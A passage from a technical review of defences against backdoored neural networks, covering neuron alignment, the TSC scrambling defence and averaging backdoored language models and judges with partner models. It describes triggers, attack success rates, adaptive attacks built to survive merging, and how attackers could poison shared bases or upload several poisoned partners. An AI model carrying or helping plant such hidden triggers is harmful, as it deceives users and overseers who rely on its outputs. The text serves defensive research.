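A and B give the same answer to every question, and their average cannot answer any. A network a fraction $\lambda$ of the way from A to B has the output

$$(1-2\lambda)^2\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

The remaining fraction of the signal is $(1-2\lambda)^2$, which is 25% at $\lambda=0.25$ and 4% at $\lambda=0.4$. One factor of $(1-2\lambda)$ comes from the hidden layer, where each neuron mixes the two numbers, and the other comes from the output weights, which partly cancel. A deeper network has more layers where signal can be lost this way.

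Separately trained networks also learn somewhat different features, so they are never exact reorderings of each other, but the result is similar. *Model Assembly Learning with Heterogeneous Layer Weight Merging* (2025) warns that the loss barrier between them can be "catastrophic", and *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) notes that the loss often stays low along a straight line between them once one accounts for symmetries such as neuron order.

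### Putting the neurons back in order

Neuron alignment means finding the reordering of one network that best matches another. Peng and colleagues describe a common method. Feed both networks the same clean examples, record what every neuron in a layer computes, and choose the permutation $P$ that makes the two records as similar as possible:

$$\hat P_l = \arg\min_{P}\ \sum_i \big\| x^A_{i,l} - P\,x^B_{i,l} \big\|^2$$

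Here $x^A_{i,l}$ lists the activations of layer $l$ in network A on example $i$. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for pairing up two sets with the smallest total over the pairs, finds the best $P$ without trying every ordering. For networks A and B in the table and the inputs (4, 1) and (1, 3), the sum is 26 if B's neurons keep their order and 0 if they swap. After the swap, B has the same weights as A, so averaging the two leaves the weights unchanged.

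*Model Merging* (2026) summarises two alternatives from Ainsworth and colleagues. One matches neurons by comparing the networks' weights and needs no data. The other learns the permutation of neurons by directly lowering the merged network's loss.

Aligning neurons before combining networks can help a lot. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that aligned networks share a loss basin, and Ainsworth and colleagues later aligned large ResNets and connected them with no loss barrier. Finding the permutation of neurons took seconds to minutes. Tatro and colleagues found that alignment also helps when the path between networks is a curve. For networks trained to resist adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes), it improved both accuracy and robustness along the path.

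Even well-matched neurons are not identical, so averaging them weakens their signal. If two neurons have equal standard deviations and a correlation of $\rho$, the standard deviation of their mean is $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ times as large. With $\rho = 0.5$ this factor is about 0.87, and if the same shrinkage happened in each of 16 layers, the standard deviation at the output would be only about a tenth of its original size. Jordan and colleagues designed REPAIR to correct this by rescaling each neuron of the merged network so that its mean and standard deviation lie between those of the two originals. Recomputing the batch-normalisation averages after path repair has a similar effect.

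Permutation alignment still fails in several situations. Ainsworth and colleagues could not reliably join networks with few neurons per layer, and they suspect that reordering is only part of what relates two trained networks. Rescaling is another part. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weight by 10 does not change what the network computes. But if someone does this to the first neuron of a copy of network A, averaging the copy with the original gives $3.025\,x_1 - x_2$, which wrongly picks $x_1$ for the input (1, 3). The neurons were already in the right order, so no permutation helps. Ordinary training rarely produces such lopsided weights, but an attacker could introduce them into a finished model in seconds. This would sabotage the merge, but the defender would notice the lost accuracy.

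Path repair also fails on some networks until someone reorders their neurons. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that for certain two-layer linear networks, the perfect solutions form two sets that no curve of perfect solutions connects. Reordering a network's neurons can move it from one set to the other.

### Networks with different shapes

Reordering neurons doesn't help when the two models' weights can't be paired one to one. A layer joining 512 neurons to 512 others has 262,144 weights, and one joining 768 to 768 has 589,824, so the two layers can't be averaged weight by weight. The same problem arises when one model has more layers than the other. According to *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?* (2026), even merging methods that align neurons largely assume a shared backbone or compatible arrays of weights.

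Hidden neurons can go in any order, but each output neuron stands for a particular answer, so the models must share a task. A two-way sentiment classifier and a ten-way topic classifier have final layers of different sizes, so those layers can't be averaged. Two sentiment classifiers can be averaged only if both list "negative" and "positive" in the same order. Otherwise, the average mixes one model's weights for "negative" with the other's weights for "positive". A defender who knows the labels can reorder one model's outputs to match the other's, but this doesn't work for models that answer different questions.

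Several recent papers try to merge across architectures anyway. *Training-free Heterogeneous Model Merging* (2025) handles different depths by treating runs of similar layers in the deeper model as one segment, and reports results close to same-shape merging on image and text tasks. *Model Assembly Learning with Heterogeneous Layer Weight Merging* brings in weights from other models layer by layer. For language models with billions of weights, *Rethinking Heterogeneous LLM Merging* (2026) considers the simpler method of adapting the dimensions without training and then interpolating. *Exploring Heterogeneous Model Merging Approach for Complex Knowledge Transfer* (2026) inserts parameters from specialised models, such as search rankers or code generators, into a general Qwen model with 3 billion weights.

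These methods aim to transfer abilities from one model to another, and there seems to be no published test of any of them against a backdoor. *Model Assembly Learning* finds that the merged network keeps a low loss only while the share of foreign weights stays below a threshold, but diluting a backdoor requires a large share. A method that can move a specialist model's skill into a differently shaped network might also move the specialist's backdoor. Other approaches, such as distillation, train one model to imitate another's outputs. These work across architectures but, unlike averaging, need data and optimisation.

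### A defence that scrambles the neurons on purpose

A defender without a suitable partner model can use the suspect model itself, as Peng and colleagues do in Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC). A copy of a network with its neurons reordered has the same architecture and computes the same function, but its weights can be far from the original's. TSC uses the copy most misaligned with the original, the one for which averaging does the most damage, and then repairs the clean behaviour.

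For an ordinary classifier, the defender needs 5% of the clean training data and must know how the model was originally trained. Each round has five steps.

1. Run the clean data through the suspect model and record its activations. For each layer, find the permutation that makes a copy's activations as *different* as possible from the original's, which is the alignment problem with the minimum replaced by a maximum. Apply it to the copy.
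2. Train a Bézier curve between the model and the scrambled copy on clean data for 200 passes, and keep the network at $t=0.4$.
3. Realign that network with the model that entered the round, this time minimising the difference in activations.
4. Train a second curve, again for 200 passes on clean data, between the model that entered the round and the realigned network. Keep the network at $t=0.4$.
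5. Fine-tune the result for five passes at a very low learning rate, and pass it to the next round.

The repair takes three rounds. In the toy example, the first step would choose the swapped copy of network A, because swapping gives a difference of 26 and leaving the copy alone gives 0. The network at $t=0.4$ on the straight line from A to that copy keeps 4% of the signal. In a backdoored network, the response to the trigger should weaken in the same way, and the clean training in step 2 does not push the network to restore it.

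The second stage is needed because, as Peng and colleagues found, loss on clean images also rises along the first curve, so the resulting network would perform poorly on them. Realigning this network and joining it to the incoming model recovers accuracy, though some loss remains. This step also mixes the backdoored model's weights back in. On the straight line from which the second curve starts, the incoming model directly supplies 60% of the weights at $t=0.4$, which helps explain why a single round left the SSBA backdoor working in Peng and colleagues' example. After three rounds, the original model's direct share falls to about 22%.

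Realigning on clean data may also help by leaving neurons that fire only when the trigger is present out of place, because clean activations can't be used to match them with other neurons. Peng and colleagues make a related point, that alignment on clean examples steers the second curve towards a basin for clean data.

TSC trains six curves, each for 200 passes over 2,500 images. That makes 3 million image presentations, 60% of the 5 million used to train the original CIFAR-10 model. Peng and colleagues used only 500,000 for path repair's single curve, so part of TSC's advantage could come from the extra training. Their plots allow a fairer comparison for TSC's first curve, which had as many passes as path repair's. Towards the middle of that curve, ASR and clean accuracy both fell much faster than along the path-repair curve, so the scrambling has an effect of its own.

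### What the theorem bounds

The theorem about endpoint activations and the loss bound comes from Peng and colleagues, who use it to support TSC. It compares two curves from the same network A, one to a network B and the other to a network C. It applies to plain layered networks that already have a low loss, and it assumes that the activation function and the loss are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that a small change in their input can change their output only in proportion. It also has three conditions:

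- In every layer, A's activations on the dataset are at least as close to B's as to C's.
- Each layer of B has the same overall weight size (the root of the sum of the squared weights) as the matching layer of C.
- The bends of the two curves, meaning the amounts by which training moved them off the straight line, also match in size layer by layer.

Under these conditions there are upper bounds $U_{A,B}$ and $U_{A,C}$ on the average loss along the curves, with

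$$\ell_{A,B} \le U_{A,B}, \qquad \ell_{A,C} \le U_{A,C}, \qquad U_{A,B} \le U_{A,C}$$

The proof bounds how far the activations of a network on the curve can differ from those of its endpoints. In the first layer, its activations on an input $x$ differ from A's by at most $t\,M_1 + 2t(1-t)\,\|\tilde W_1\|\,\|x\|$, where $M_1$ is the distance between the endpoints' first-layer activations and $\tilde W_1$ is the first layer of the bend. Each later layer multiplies the possible difference by the size of its weights and adds more. Reordering neurons doesn't change the size of the weights, so the second condition holds automatically for a scrambled copy, and the bound is at least as high for a scrambled copy as for an aligned one.

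As before, a higher upper bound does not guarantee a higher loss. If one curve has a bound of 5 and the other a bound of 50, the loss on triggered images could still be 0.1 along both, with the backdoor working perfectly. Only a lower bound on the loss could rule this out, and none is available.

The third condition is also doubtful in the case that matters. A curve between a model and its unscrambled copy does not need to bend, because every network on it is the same model, but a curve to the scrambled copy must bend a long way to recover the clean behaviour. A bigger bend only raises the upper bound, so the ordering still holds, but the bound becomes even looser. The comparison with ordinary path repair, where the other endpoint is a fine-tuned copy, needs one more assumption. A bound on the backdoor loss depends on how far apart the activations are on *triggered* inputs, but the defender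 chose the permutation using clean inputs.

So the case for TSC rests on its experiments. The theorem is related to an earlier one by Tatro and colleagues. According to Peng and colleagues, that earlier theorem covers only straight lines, although Tatro and colleagues present it as a result about curves.

### Results against published attacks

TSC brought the ASR below 15% on every attack that Peng and colleagues list, across CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet100. On the VGG and Inception networks, where path repair had failed against the white square, TSC brought that trigger's ASR below 2% and kept every trigger's ASR at or below 9.1%. On encoders trained with SimCLR, the highest ASR after TSC was 10.3%.

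Low poisoning rates made the backdoors harder to remove. With 10% of the images poisoned, one or two rounds were enough for several attacks, but at 1% the defence needed all three rounds. The table gives the ASR at the 1% rate on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet. FT-SAM fine-tunes the network with an optimiser designed to find flat regions of the loss, and SAU trains it against adversarial examples that the backdoored and repaired models share. The SAPA attack shapes its poisoned images so that the backdoor sits in a flat region.

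| Trigger | No defence | Path repair | FT-SAM | SAU | TSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (white square) | 74.7% | 18.1% | 1.6% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| Blended | 94.9% | 93.1% | 49.4% | 36.2% | 12.5% |
| LF | 86.4% | 84.1% | 11.7% | 18.1% | 11.7% |
| SIG | 83.4% | 86.3% | 37.7% | 33.7% | 11.0% |
| SBL with the Blended trigger | 91.8% | 95.0% | 82.6% | 16.3% | 6.7% |
| SAPA | 100.0% | 100.0% | 79.8% | 2.0% | 7.4% |
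| Narcissus | 82.9% | 49.8% | 26.8% | 3.2% | 7.9% |

SAU did better than TSC against SAPA and Narcissus, but its results were erratic. In this table, it cut clean accuracy to 65% on the white square, while TSC had no bad results.

How often TSC succeeds depends heavily on the 15% cut-off, however. The highest ASR it left was 14.48%, for Narcissus with 5% poisoning, so about one triggered image in seven still received the attacker's chosen label. *TARE* (Xu, Xu and Zhu, 2026), an audit of how researchers report on backdoor defences, counts a backdoor as removed only if ASR is at most 5%. By that standard, TSC succeeded on 19 of the 35 CIFAR-10 models that had a working backdoor. On the Blended trigger, it left an ASR of 8.8% to 12.5%. *TARE* reports an ASR of 2% to 3% for networks never trained on that trigger, and 11% to 16% for networks with just ten Blended images in their training data.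 TSC therefore seems to weaken this backdoor greatly without fully removing it.

The reported results may also overstate how well the method works, because Peng and colleagues chose $t=0.4$ and three rounds after averaging results over twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 that are included in the main results. The same values worked on ImageNet100 and GTSRB, which supports the choice, although the triggers were mostly the same.

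### An attacker who prepares for TSC

Peng and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack, modelled on a technique for training a whole curve of networks at once. The attacker starts with a backdoored model and makes a scrambled copy as the defender would, except that he uses poisoned data to find the permutation. He then trains the curve between the two on poisoned data, endpoints included, as the path-aware attacker of 2020 did, and releases one endpoint. The aim is for the whole region between the model and its scrambled copy to carry the backdoor.

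TSC removed these backdoors about as well as the ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with 5% poisoning, the prepared models had an ASR between 87% and 99% before repair and at most 7.3% after it. For each of the eight triggers, the final ASR was either lower than for the unprepared version or less than 0.6 percentage points higher. The highest final ASR on ImageNet100 was 9.6%, for Blended, compared with 6.4% without preparation. On SimCLR encoders, the highest was 6.1%.

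Like the 2020 attack, this attack poisoned a curve that the defender never used. TSC makes it harder to guess which curve the defender will use, because the defender computes a new permutation from the released weights and many permutations scramble a network about equally well. In Peng and colleagues' plots for the white square, the defender's first curve runs through a region with a much higher loss on triggered images than the region the attacker had prepared. The attacker also prepared only for the first of six curves. Peng and colleagues write that they converted all of their earlier attacks, but they report results for only eight. The missing attacks, SBL, SAPA and Narcissus, are the ones built to make backdoors durable or to tie them to ordinary features.

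An attacker could instead plant a backdoor that scrambling doesn't affect. The toy network shows that this is possible in principle. Suppose both of its neurons get an extra input that is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, with a weight of 100, and the output weights change from 1 and −1 to 1.05 and −0.95. On clean inputs the network still answers correctly, with outputs of 3.25 for (4, 1) and −1.8 for (1, 3). The trigger adds 10 to either output, so the network answers that $x_1$ is larger in both cases. Averaging the network with its swapped copy reduces the clean outputs to 0.25 and 0.2, but the trigger still adds exactly 10. The backdoor survives because both neurons give the trigger the same weight, so swapping them doesn't change its effect.

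A real network has thousands of neurons, and the defender might weaken such a backdoor through clean training or spot the unusual weights. Still, the example casts doubt on the idea that scrambling harms the clean task and the backdoor alike. Nobody seems to have tested TSC against an attacker who spreads the backdoor this way, or against one who runs the full three rounds in advance and adjusts the model until the backdoor survives.

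### The lack of independent tests

Every result for TSC comes from the people who proposed it. Abad and colleagues cite the method in their survey, and Xu and colleagues credit Peng and colleagues with measuring how much it harms a model that has no backdoor, which few papers do. But Xu and colleagues do not list TSC among the defences they re-ran, and no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026.

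Replication matters here because the same defence can give very different results in different setups. Xu and colleagues applied fine-tuning with the same settings to white-square-style backdoors in two setups. In BackdoorBench, the public toolkit that Peng and colleagues used as the basis for their supervised experiments, fine-tuning left an ASR of 1.5% and removed the backdoor in all 11 runs. In their own setup, with a slightly different ResNet and half the poisoning rate, it left an ASR of 37% and succeeded in one of eight runs. TSC might be more consistent than fine-tuning because it moves the weights much further, but so far it has been tested in only one group's setup and only on image networks, whereas many of the models that people now download and merge are language models.

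## Averaging a backdoored language model with other models

Arora and colleagues were the first to propose merging models to remove backdoors, and they developed the idea on language models. In their main experiments, they fine-tuned BERT-base, an early and fairly small model, to classify text. They poisoned a fifth of the training examples and then averaged the backdoored classifier with up to five others. Averaging with five models removed most of the backdoor, but when they used only one, the backdoor still worked on between a third and two thirds of the triggered inputs.

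### How averaging dilutes a backdoor

An invented example shows why the number of partner models matters. Suppose a film-review classifier scores each label and answers with the higher one. On a certain positive review, "positive" leads by 4 points. The backdoor adds 10 points to "negative" whenever the trigger is present, and it must add more than 4 to change the answer. The defender averages this model with clean partners that also put "positive" ahead by 4 and do not react to the trigger. Suppose also that scores are linear in the weights, so that averaging the weights averages the scores.

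| Models averaged | Lead of "positive" | Points added by the backdoor | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model alone | 4 | 10 | negative |
| With one clean partner | 4 | 5 | negative |
| With two clean partners | 4 | 3.3 | positive |
| With five clean partners | 4 | 1.7 | positive |

Suppose the backdoor adds $b$ points, the correct label leads by $m$, and the defender averages $n$ models. The backdoor fires when $b/n > m$. The lead varies between reviews. A glowing review with a lead of 6 no longer flips after the defender adds one partner, but a lukewarm one with a lead of 1 still flips after five. The ASR is the share of reviews whose lead is smaller than $b/n$, so it tends to fall gradually as the defender adds partners.

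Real networks are not linear, so the example can underestimate or overestimate how well averaging works. A backdoor may need one weight to detect the trigger and another to act on it. If averaging with a clean partner halves both, the 10 points fall to 2.5 instead of 5. But a poorly matched partner may also shrink the lead of the correct label, and then a weaker backdoor is enough to change the prediction.

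The partners can also have backdoors, provided their triggers differ. A partner with a different trigger responds to this one as it would to ordinary text and adds nothing to the attacker's label, so it dilutes the backdoor as well as a clean model would. If $k$ of the $n$ models respond to the same trigger with the same label, the backdoor adds $10k/n$ points. With three such models out of six, it would add 5 points, enough to flip the review with a lead of 4 again.

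### Five backdoored film-review classifiers

Arora and colleagues tested this on SST-2, a collection of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. They trained five classifiers, each with a different trigger meant to make it output "negative". The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), and its last column shows how often a clean model labels the same triggered reviews "negative".

| Trigger | No defence | One clean partner | All five backdoored models | All five plus a clean model | Clean model alone |
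|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (rare strings such as "cf") | 100% | 59.3% | 17.3% | 12.7% | 8.6% |
| InsertSent (a fixed sentence) | 100% | 34.7% | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Syntactic (an unusual sentence structure) | 95.7% | 38.5% | 20.6% | 19.2% | 16.8% |
| LWS (synonym swaps) | 97.9% | 66.1% | 37.2% | 32.0% | 21.5% |
| BITE (words that already lean towards one label) | 81.5% | 58.0% | 48.6% | 47.5% | 41.4% |

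Averaging five backdoored models worked much better than averaging one backdoored model with one clean model. Each backdoored model makes up only a fifth of the five-model merge but half of the two-model merge, so this doesn't show that backdoored partners are better than clean ones. Adding a clean sixth model to the five lowered the ASR for BadNet and LWS by about 5 points and made little difference to the others, as expected when each backdoored model's share falls only from a fifth to a sixth.

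Clean accuracy stayed at about 93% in every merge, so a defender checking accuracy could not distinguish the six-model merge from the two-model merge, where BadNet still worked on most reviews.

The merging method made little difference to the attack success rate (ASR). Plain averaging left an average ASR of 23.1%. Fisher merging, which gives more weight to parameters that matter more to each model, left 23.5%, and TIES, which drops small parameter changes and resolves disagreements about their sign, left 22.8%. The share of poisoned training data also made little difference. For the synonym trigger, ASR after merging was 26.8% when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the data and 32.0% at 20%.

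### Partners trained on other data or for longer

All six of those classifiers were trained on the same reviews. A defender will rarely find five other classifiers trained on the same data, so Arora and colleagues also tried clean sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB (film reviews), Yelp (reviews of local businesses) and Amazon (product reviews).

One such partner lowered ASR much less than a clean SST-2 model did. BadNet's ASR was 99.5% with the IMDB partner (almost the same as with no defense), 84.8% with Yelp, and 78.0% with Amazon. With two partners, it ranged from 22.3% (Yelp and Amazon) to 53.8% (IMDB and Yelp). With all three, it fell to 13.1%, close to the 12.7% from the six-model merge, which used two more models.

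IMDB was the weakest partner, which is odd because it is the only one of the three that consists of film reviews. The reason may be that it has only 25,000 labelled training reviews, while the usual versions of the other two have hundreds of thousands or millions. A model fine-tuned on less data would normally stay closer to BERT's original weights and might give the correct label a smaller lead. In the invented example, a partner with a lead of 1 would cut the average lead from 4 to 2.5, and the backdoor, at half strength, would flip many more reviews.

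A harder test used eight sentiment models from the public repository Hugging Face, which other people had fine-tuned on data such as tweets and poems. Arora and colleagues merged each of the 28 possible pairs with a backdoored SST-2 model and found a large drop in attack success rate (ASR). For the BITE attack, the rate was close to that of a clean model. Nobody had checked whether the eight models were safe, and a real defender would also have to use unchecked models.

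Arora and colleagues also varied training length, training clean and backdoored models for 3, 6 or 9 passes over the data and averaging them in pairs. Averaging was less effective against the backdoor whenever the backdoored model had trained for longer than the clean one. In the worst case, with 9 passes for the backdoored model and 3 for the clean one, the ASR was 67.3%. Longer training probably makes the backdoor's contribution larger, and a briefly trained clean model does less to offset it.

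They nonetheless conclude that the method's effectiveness does not depend on training length, based on a second experiment that merged all six models at once. Each model could have trained for 3, 6 or 9 passes, and they evaluated a random 200 of the 729 possible combinations. The ASR varied but stayed far below that of the undefended models.

This supports the narrower conclusion that enough partners make up for a difference in training. If longer training raised the backdoor's contribution in the invented example from 10 points to 15, one partner would leave 7.5 and five would leave 2.5. The random sample was also unlikely to include the worst case, a 9-pass backdoored model with five 3-pass partners. For any one backdoor, only one of the 729 combinations fits that description, and a sample of 200 has about a 27% chance of including it. A defender with one partner should go by the 67.3%,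 because he often cannot find out how long the attacker trained, and an attacker who expects merging can train for longer.

### Why the ASR of a clean model matters

After the six-model merge, BITE still had an ASR of 47.5%. Most of that figure is not evidence that the merge failed, because a clean model gives the attacker's label to 41.4% of the same reviews.

Some triggers can change a text drastically. Arora and colleagues give the example of a tweet that calls someone a clown, taken from OLID, a dataset for detecting offensive language. The synonym attack changes "clown" to "performer". A model that labels the new tweet "not offensive" gives the answer the attacker wants, but that answer is arguably also correct. In another example, the BITE attack changes a positive review to say that a film "misses its mark" instead of "hits its mark".

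The fairest measure is therefore how much of the attacker's gain over a clean model survives the merge:

$$\text{share remaining} = \frac{\text{ASR}_{\text{merged}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}{\text{ASR}_{\text{backdoored}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{clean}}}$$

The table applies this to the six-model merge on four datasets, with ASR averaged over the five triggers.

| Dataset | Attacker's label | Backdoored | After merging | Clean model | Share of gain remaining |
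|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | negative | 95.0% | 23.1% | 18.4% | 6% |
| OLID (offensive tweets) | not offensive | 96.8% | 50.5% | 42.4% | 15% |
| AG News (news topics) | sports | 91.0% | 2.8% | 2.1% | 1% |
| QNLI (does a text answer a question?) | entailment | 98.9% | 26.5% | 15.4% | 13% |

The repair was fairly successful on OLID, where the ASR was 50.5% and a clean model would have scored 42.4%. The ASR on QNLI was much lower, at 26.5%, but nearly as large a share of the backdoor's increase in ASR remained. The repair was also weaker in some cases than these averages suggest. On QNLI, the fixed-sentence trigger still had an ASR of 28.9%, compared with 11.7% for a clean model, so the backdoor plainly still had an effect.

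By the fixed 15% limit on attack success rate (ASR) that Peng and colleagues use for images, a clean SST-2 model would count as backdoored for three of the five triggers. ASR can also be misleading when comparing different kinds of defence. DAN, which tries to detect triggered inputs and filter them out, had an average ASR of 27.2% on OLID. This is well below the clean model's ASR because DAN also filters out texts that a clean model would mislabel. DAN also needs to know in advance how many of the inputs are poisoned, which a defender doesn't know.

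The problem also affects models other than classifiers. In *BadJudge*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) backdoored language models that grade other models' answers. In one version of the attack, the trigger makes the judge give a competitor's answers the lowest mark. The attack success rate (ASR) was 96.2%, but a judge without the backdoor already gave the lowest mark to 68.8% of these answers.

### Larger models and models that write text

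Arora and colleagues repeated the six-model merge on RoBERTa-large and on two models with 7 billion weights each, Llama-2 and Mistral. On SST-2 the merge left BadNet at 5% to 8% and the synonym trigger at 21% to 22%, somewhat lower than on BERT. They fine-tuned Llama-2 and Mistral with LoRA, a common way to adapt models of this size, which trains a small add-on to some of the weight matrices instead of all the weights.

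Averaging worked better, and with fewer partner models, on models that follow instructions and write free text. Arora and colleagues took backdoored models made by other researchers and averaged each with a single clean one. One backdoored model classified any text containing the trigger phrase as positive. Its ASR fell from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for a clean model. Another, from a 2023 competition on detecting hidden backdoors, wrote a string chosen by the attacker. Its ASR fell from 98.5% to 2.0%, whether the model always chose its most likely words or sampled among them. A third had learned to mention McDonald's, but it did so in only 3.4% of answers before averaging, so the drop to 0.2% is little evidence that averaging removes backdoors.

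These results are surprisingly good, since averaging BERT with a single clean model had left attack success rates of 34.7% to 66.1%. Part of the explanation may be that the attack succeeds only if the weakened backdoor still makes the model get every word of a long string right. That can't explain the first model's result, because that model only had to choose a label.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Lethe*, have since obtained similar results by merging the backdoored model with one clean model. Because a suitable clean model may be hard to find, the defender trains one. In their setting, the defender supplied a model to a company for fine-tuning and so has a trusted copy of the original. The defender fine-tunes this copy with LoRA on 10% of the clean data, then merges it with the model the company returned. This requires clean data, which plain averaging does not, but the defender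 knows where the clean model came from.

In tests of five attacks on SST-2 with GPT2-XL, Llama-2 and a DeepSeek-R1 model, merging alone left an attack success rate (ASR) of at most 9.1% in all 15 cases. For CBA, an attack that requires two trigger words in different parts of the prompt, merging lowered the ASR from 100% to 8.9% on Llama-2 and to 3.8% on GPT2-XL. Fine-tuning on clean data left it at 100% on both models.

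Fine-tuning on clean text may barely change a model that already handles such text well, but averaging moves every weight towards the partner model's, whether or not this lowers the loss on clean text. This helps against a backdoor that clean training hardly affects, although in several other cases that Chen and colleagues tested, fine-tuning did as well as their method or better.

Chen and colleagues merge along an arc instead of a straight line, but this should make little difference. The weights of two models fine-tuned from the same base have almost the same direction, so the arc and the line nearly coincide. Their complete defence, which also adds dictionary definitions of key words to the prompt, cut the ASR of CBA on a 13-billion-weight Llama-2 from 100% to 5.2% on a different task, recognising emotions in tweets. The definitions do little by themselves, so the merge probably accounts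 for most of that drop.

Backdoors in conversation were harder to remove. One attack spreads its triggers over several turns of a chat and makes the model give harmful answers. Merging alone lowered its attack success rate from 65% to 11% on GPT2-XL and from 38% to 9% on Llama-2. In one printed example, the merged DeepSeek model still gave advice on which cars are easiest to steal, and refused only when the prompt included the definitions.

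Tong and colleagues combined two backdoored judges, both fine-tuned Mistral models. One scored answers from 1 to 5, and the other chose the better of two answers. The trigger, apparently "cf" in both cases, made the first judge give a 5 and the second prefer the attacker's answer. Averaging their weights equally lowered the scoring judge's attack success rate from 93.8% to 0%. Its mean score for the attacker's answers fell from 4.9 to 1.6, about the same as GPT-4o-mini's.

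The two backdoors shared a trigger but led to different outputs, and a push towards "the first answer is better" does not reinforce the mark "5". So partners can have the same trigger, as long as they don't also have the same output. The test used only 80 prompts, and one partner removed the backdoor more completely than simple dilution predicts.

Merging can remove a backdoor from a model that writes text even when the other models were trained for different tasks. As a baseline for its own attack, *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an ordinary backdoor that made a Llama-3 model with 8 billion weights write "merging" whenever "MG" appeared in the input. This model had been fine-tuned to recognise paraphrases, and was merged with two clean models, one fine-tuned for question answering and the other for detecting hate speech. The ASR fell from 100% to 0% on all three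 tasks with each of four merging methods. A clean model would almost never write "merging" on these tasks, so an ASR of 0% means the trigger no longer worked.

The least favourable replication is the most recent. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment* concerns a backdoor that its makers built to work after a merge, so it should be harder to dilute than an ordinary one. *Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) reports the ASR after plain averaging of two to seven models:

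| Models averaged | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 91.7% | 87.5% | 16.7% | 4.2% | 0% | 0% |

These percentages are all multiples of 1/24, so the test probably had only 24 prompts or a small multiple of that. The drop between three models and four is still too large to be chance. It resembles the invented example, with a backdoor that works at a third of the weight and fails at a quarter.

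Arora and colleagues attribute dilution to the backdoor becoming a minority among the merged models. Yet in the three-model merge it was already outnumbered two to one and still worked 87.5% of the time. Whether the backdoor survives depends on its strength relative to the correct answer's lead, so the number of partner models needed varies with both. Arora and colleagues leave the best number as an open question. A defender can add partners until clean accuracy starts to fall, but cannot tell without the trigger whether there are enough.

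## Partner models that share a poisoned base or an attacker

Averaging weakens a backdoor only if most of the other models in the average lack it. A defender who collects partners from a public repository cannot assume this. The partners may all descend from one poisoned pretrained model, or one attacker may have uploaded several of them. Even unrelated, honest developers can publish models with the same backdoor if they trained on the same poisoned public dataset, a possibility that Arora and colleagues mention.

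### What an average keeps

Suppose an attacker plants a change $p$ in a base model with weights $w_0$, and $n$ people fine-tune the result. Model $i$ then has the weights $w_0 + p + d_i$, where $d_i$ is what its own fine-tuning added. The average is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(w_0 + p + d_i) = w_0 + p + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i$$

Averaging divides each model's own contribution by $n$ but leaves $p$ unchanged. In the film-review example from the last section, the backdoor adds 10 points to "negative" and has to overcome a 4-point lead for "positive". The table shows how many of the 10 points remain after averaging.

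| Where the backdoor is | 3 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| In one model | 3.3 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| In two models from one attacker | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| In the base model | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Fine-tuning may erase part of the planted change before anyone merges the models, and the merged model then keeps the average of what survived. If one of three models has lost 70% of the backdoor and the others none, the backdoor adds 3, 10 and 10 points in the separate models and 7.7 in the merged one. The defender would have done better to use the first model alone.

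With $k$ poisoned uploads of the same backdoor among the $n$ averaged models, the answer stays correct only if $10k/n < 4$, so the defender needs more than 2.5 models in total for every poisoned one. Adding more partners from the same repository doesn't help if the attacker owns more than 40% of the suitable models there, because the poisoned share of the average tends towards the attacker's share of those models. Uploading a model costs almost nothing, so a narrow task with few published models could be an easy target.

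The eight Hugging Face models that Arora and colleagues used as unchecked partners show how easily partners could share an attacker or a poisoned base. Two of them have the same uploader, so in one of the 28 pairings a single account supplied two of the three merged models. Nothing suggests that either model is malicious. All eight also started from the same BERT, so every pairing depended on that base being clean.

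Combining models can fail to remove a backdoor that occupies the same weights in each. Models with the same trigger don't necessarily have the backdoor in the same weights. In the 2020 test, path repair could clean two endpoint networks poisoned with the same data because each had learned the backdoor separately. Models fine-tuned from a poisoned base inherit the backdoor in the same weights.

### Backdoors that resemble each other

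Between identical and unrelated backdoors there is a middle case, in which an attacker plants similar backdoors separately in several models. Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Vectors*, study it by treating a backdoor as a difference of weights. They fine-tune CLIP's image encoder for a task twice, once normally and once with a backdoor, and subtract:

$$\text{BV} = \theta_{\text{backdoored}} - \theta_{\text{clean}}$$

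Adding a growing multiple of this backdoor vector to the clean model sharply raises the ASR and hardly affects clean accuracy.

If two backdoor vectors have the same length and a cosine similarity of $c$, the component of their sum along either one is $1+c$ times the length of a single vector. In the film-review example with two poisoned models out of three, the backdoor would add $10(1+c)/3$ points. That is 3.3 points if the vectors are unrelated ($c=0$) and 4.7 if $c=0.4$, which is enough to flip the review.

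Pawlak and colleagues measured similarities of 0.39 to 0.47 for BadNets, an ordinary fixed-patch attack, and 0.60 to 0.72 for BadMerging, an attack designed for merged models. Subtracting the same clean model from two otherwise unrelated backdoored models gives a similarity of about 0.5 by itself, so only the BadMerging vectors appear unusually alike.

Their transfer tests are more convincing. They took a model with one backdoor and added the vector of a second attack, which made the first trigger work more often. The effect was strong when the two attacks differed only in the random seed or the corner where the patch was placed, and weaker when they had different target classes or came from different tasks. All five target classes on CIFAR-100 were aquatic mammals (beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale), so attacks with more distant targets might reinforce each other less.

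Arora and colleagues' condition that compromised partners be "backdoored by other patterns" is not always enough, because a patch in another corner is a different pattern yet can strengthen the first backdoor. Transfer can also be one-way. BadNets vectors strengthened BadMerging, but BadMerging vectors did not strengthen BadNets.

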